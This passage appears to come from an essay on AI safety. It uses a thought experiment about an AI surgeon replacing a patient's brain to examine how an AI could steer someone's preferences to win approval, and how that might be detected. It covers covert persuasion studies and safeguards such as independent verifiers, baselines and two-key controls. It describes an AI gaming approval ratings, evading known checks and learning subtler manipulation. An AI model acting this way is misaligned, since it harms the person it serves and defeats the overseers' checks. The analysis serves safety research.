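The ratings alone cannot distinguish these cases. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that most people would welcome. Suppose Dave was severely depressed before the operation and rated a cheerful life at 2 because he thought cheerful people were fools. A replacement part that lifted his depression could produce the same numbers as in the table, and his later rating of 9 would look like recovery.

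The father's case differs because he might have hated parenthood, as some people do, so his approval is some evidence that it was good for him. If an AI picks a part because it will make Dave approve, his approval is evidence only that the part worked. We might therefore ask how likely Dave would have been to object if the change had been bad for him. He would likely have objected if the treatment left his judgment alone, but not if it made him content with anything.

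### Tests for acceptable change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose several limits on how an AI may change someone's preferences. The AI should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape those preferences, or set the person's short-term wants against their deeper values. When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open. The person should also endorse the result. But Kanwal and Tran judge endorsement by the final preferences, so a surgeon could pass that test by installing the placid part, and the other limits would have to rule this out.

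Kanwal and Tran's most useful limit for Dave's case restricts the amount of influence. They compare the person's expected preferences at each time with a baseline, such as how the person would have developed with minimal intervention. They then limit both the distance from the baseline at any one time and the sum of the distances over the whole period. As with a baseline check, the AI cannot avoid the limit by taking small steps. The placid part would probably exceed any sensible limit, but a cure for depression might too. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or other harm.

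The baseline is harder to choose if Dave's brain is failing. Without the operation he would develop dementia and die, and nobody wants the AI to keep him close to that. The sensible comparison is with how Dave would have turned out if he had stayed healthy, but someone has to guess what that would be.

A similar difficulty affects a test that Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability. Under this test, the AI may act only if every version of the person it could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. If Dave is healthy, the test rules out the placid part, because the original Dave rates it at 2 and his present life at 7. Carroll and colleagues think the test will often be too cautious and allow only inaction.

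The test may be too permissive for a dying patient, because it would give the surgeon more freedom the more desperate the patient is. If every version of Dave rates death at 0, both parts pass, since even the original Dave rates the placid part at 2. Carroll and colleagues also exclude any option that some version of the person rates below another permitted option and no version rates above it. That rule excludes neither part here, because the original Dave rates the faithful part higher and the changed Dave rates the placid one higher.

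If the change is reversible, doctors could restore the original part and ask Dave again. He would remember what being placid was like, but would judge it with his old preferences. If he asked to go back to it, that would be much better evidence than his approval while the placid part was running. If he were horrified instead, two well-informed versions of Dave would disagree. It seems right to side with the original, because his was the brain the AI had permission to copy.

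### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

The best current evidence on covert influence by AI seems reassuring at first. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use in daily life. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever it could raise the subject naturally. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect, though a finer scale showed a small shift. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by 21 points.

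The covert effect was small partly because the chatbot had few chances to mention basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people in the covert group never heard it mentioned. The rest usually got a brief remark, which they could ignore, in a conversation about something else. Velez and colleagues explain that to have an effect, a message has to reach people and they have to accept it.

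Neither condition protects Dave. Every replacement reaches his brain, so a surgeon does not have to wait for the right topic to come up. The part also affects him whether or not he agrees with anything. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, but a changed setting in Dave's brain gives him none.

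Steering through Dave's chips would also be harder to detect. A chatbot can persuade only through what it says, so Velez and colleagues think independent auditors could find covert persuasion by checking its answers. Their participants also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one. Auditors could inspect the settings of Dave's chips, but nobody knows how to read a person's loyalty or ambition from them.

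Nobody knows how to make someone placid by adjusting artificial neurons either, so the experiment's failure to carry over does not show that an AI could steer a brain. But an AI might not need a theory of character. It could try different parts and use more of the kinds that led to better ratings. It might learn slowly from a hundred operations on one patient, but it could learn much faster from thousands of patients.

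The 21-point figure is more relevant to surgery than the 1-point figure because an AI surgeon would talk openly with Dave about each operation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. An AI that wanted Dave's signature might persuade him to give it without altering his brain first.

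### Safeguards

The most promising safeguard is to keep the surgeon separate from the AI that serves Dave. If the surgeon's score depends only on how closely each part matches measurements other people made, it gains nothing from making Dave easy to please. It could still introduce biases by accident, and a hospital that judged it by patient satisfaction would again reward it for making him easy to please.

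Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, suggest a way to remove the incentive even if one AI does both jobs. They would score the AI as if Dave's preferences had developed as they would have after some default action. If the default were the faithful part, the placid part would earn 20 points instead of 83. But they say the method is safe only where unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare a system that meets this condition to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure but survives clumsy handling. A brain mid-replacement is probably more fragile, since even random errors can build up.

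A separate verifier could take over the choices that leave room for steering. If two parts pass the test, the verifier could pick one at random, which would reduce the typical drift in patience from 2.5 to 0.5. It would also need to supply some of the candidate parts, because otherwise the surgeon could offer only ones that make Dave placid. The same rule for repairs should apply whether an error makes Dave easier or harder to deal with. A verifier from the same developer might share the surgeon's blind spots.

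Designers should also be careful about training the surgeon on the verifier's decisions. Williams and colleagues used other language models to filter problematic conversations out of the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the trained models learned subtler forms of manipulation.

If Dave and his doctors fix the acceptance tests before the first operation, the AI could not redefine a fault to suit itself. The tests need to limit the combined effect of all the parts as well as the error in each one. If engineers could measure which way each part pushed Dave's patience, finding that 75 out of 100 pushed it upwards would give them reason to suspect a bias, because random errors would produce a result that lopsided less than once in a million procedures. If they could not measure this, a baseline check that detects drift above 0.2 would usually catch the bias after about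 eight months. However, the AI must not know all the questions in the check, or it could choose parts that preserve Dave's answers and little else.

Reversible steps give people time to find problems. Doctors might keep the old tissue alive and receiving signals for several months while the new part works, and remove it only after independent tests. But switching back would erase anything Dave had learned through the new part, and a placid Dave would refuse to do it. Somebody else would need the authority to overrule him. That is a lot of power over a competent adult, so Dave would have to grant it before the first operation, for a limited period and for specified kinds of change.

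Asking Dave for consent at each stage is still worthwhile, because he may object to something nobody else has noticed. His early decisions deserve the most weight, since he makes them with mostly original tissue. Someone other than the surgeon should explain the options to him, given how persuasive AI systems already are. By the later stages, his consent should count as permission to continue but not as evidence that the earlier stages went well.

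Dave can also leave advance instructions about which changes to allow. He might let the AI reduce his fear of flying, but forbid it to change his affection for his brother or treat grief as a fault. If he worries that simulated neurons would not be conscious, he could insist on physically connected chips, which would at least protect him if integrated information theory is right. He would have to decide this beforehand, because no later test of his behaviour could show whether he was still conscious.

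Dave will not think of everything, and he may have good reasons to revise his instructions. A reasonable compromise would let him tighten the limits on the AI at any time but require a delay and an independent person's agreement before he loosened them. An AI that had made him more compliant could not immediately use his compliance to get more freedom. The rule would sometimes frustrate Dave when he had simply changed his mind, and he would have to decide at the start whether the protection was worth it.

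These arrangements would have to continue after the last operation, for as long as anyone could alter Dave's settings. He could require two keys for any change, his own and one held by someone who does not work for the AI's developer, with a log that the AI cannot edit. A failing brain may not be able to wait for the second key, so he could let the AI restore the last approved settings by itself in an emergency, but not install new ones.
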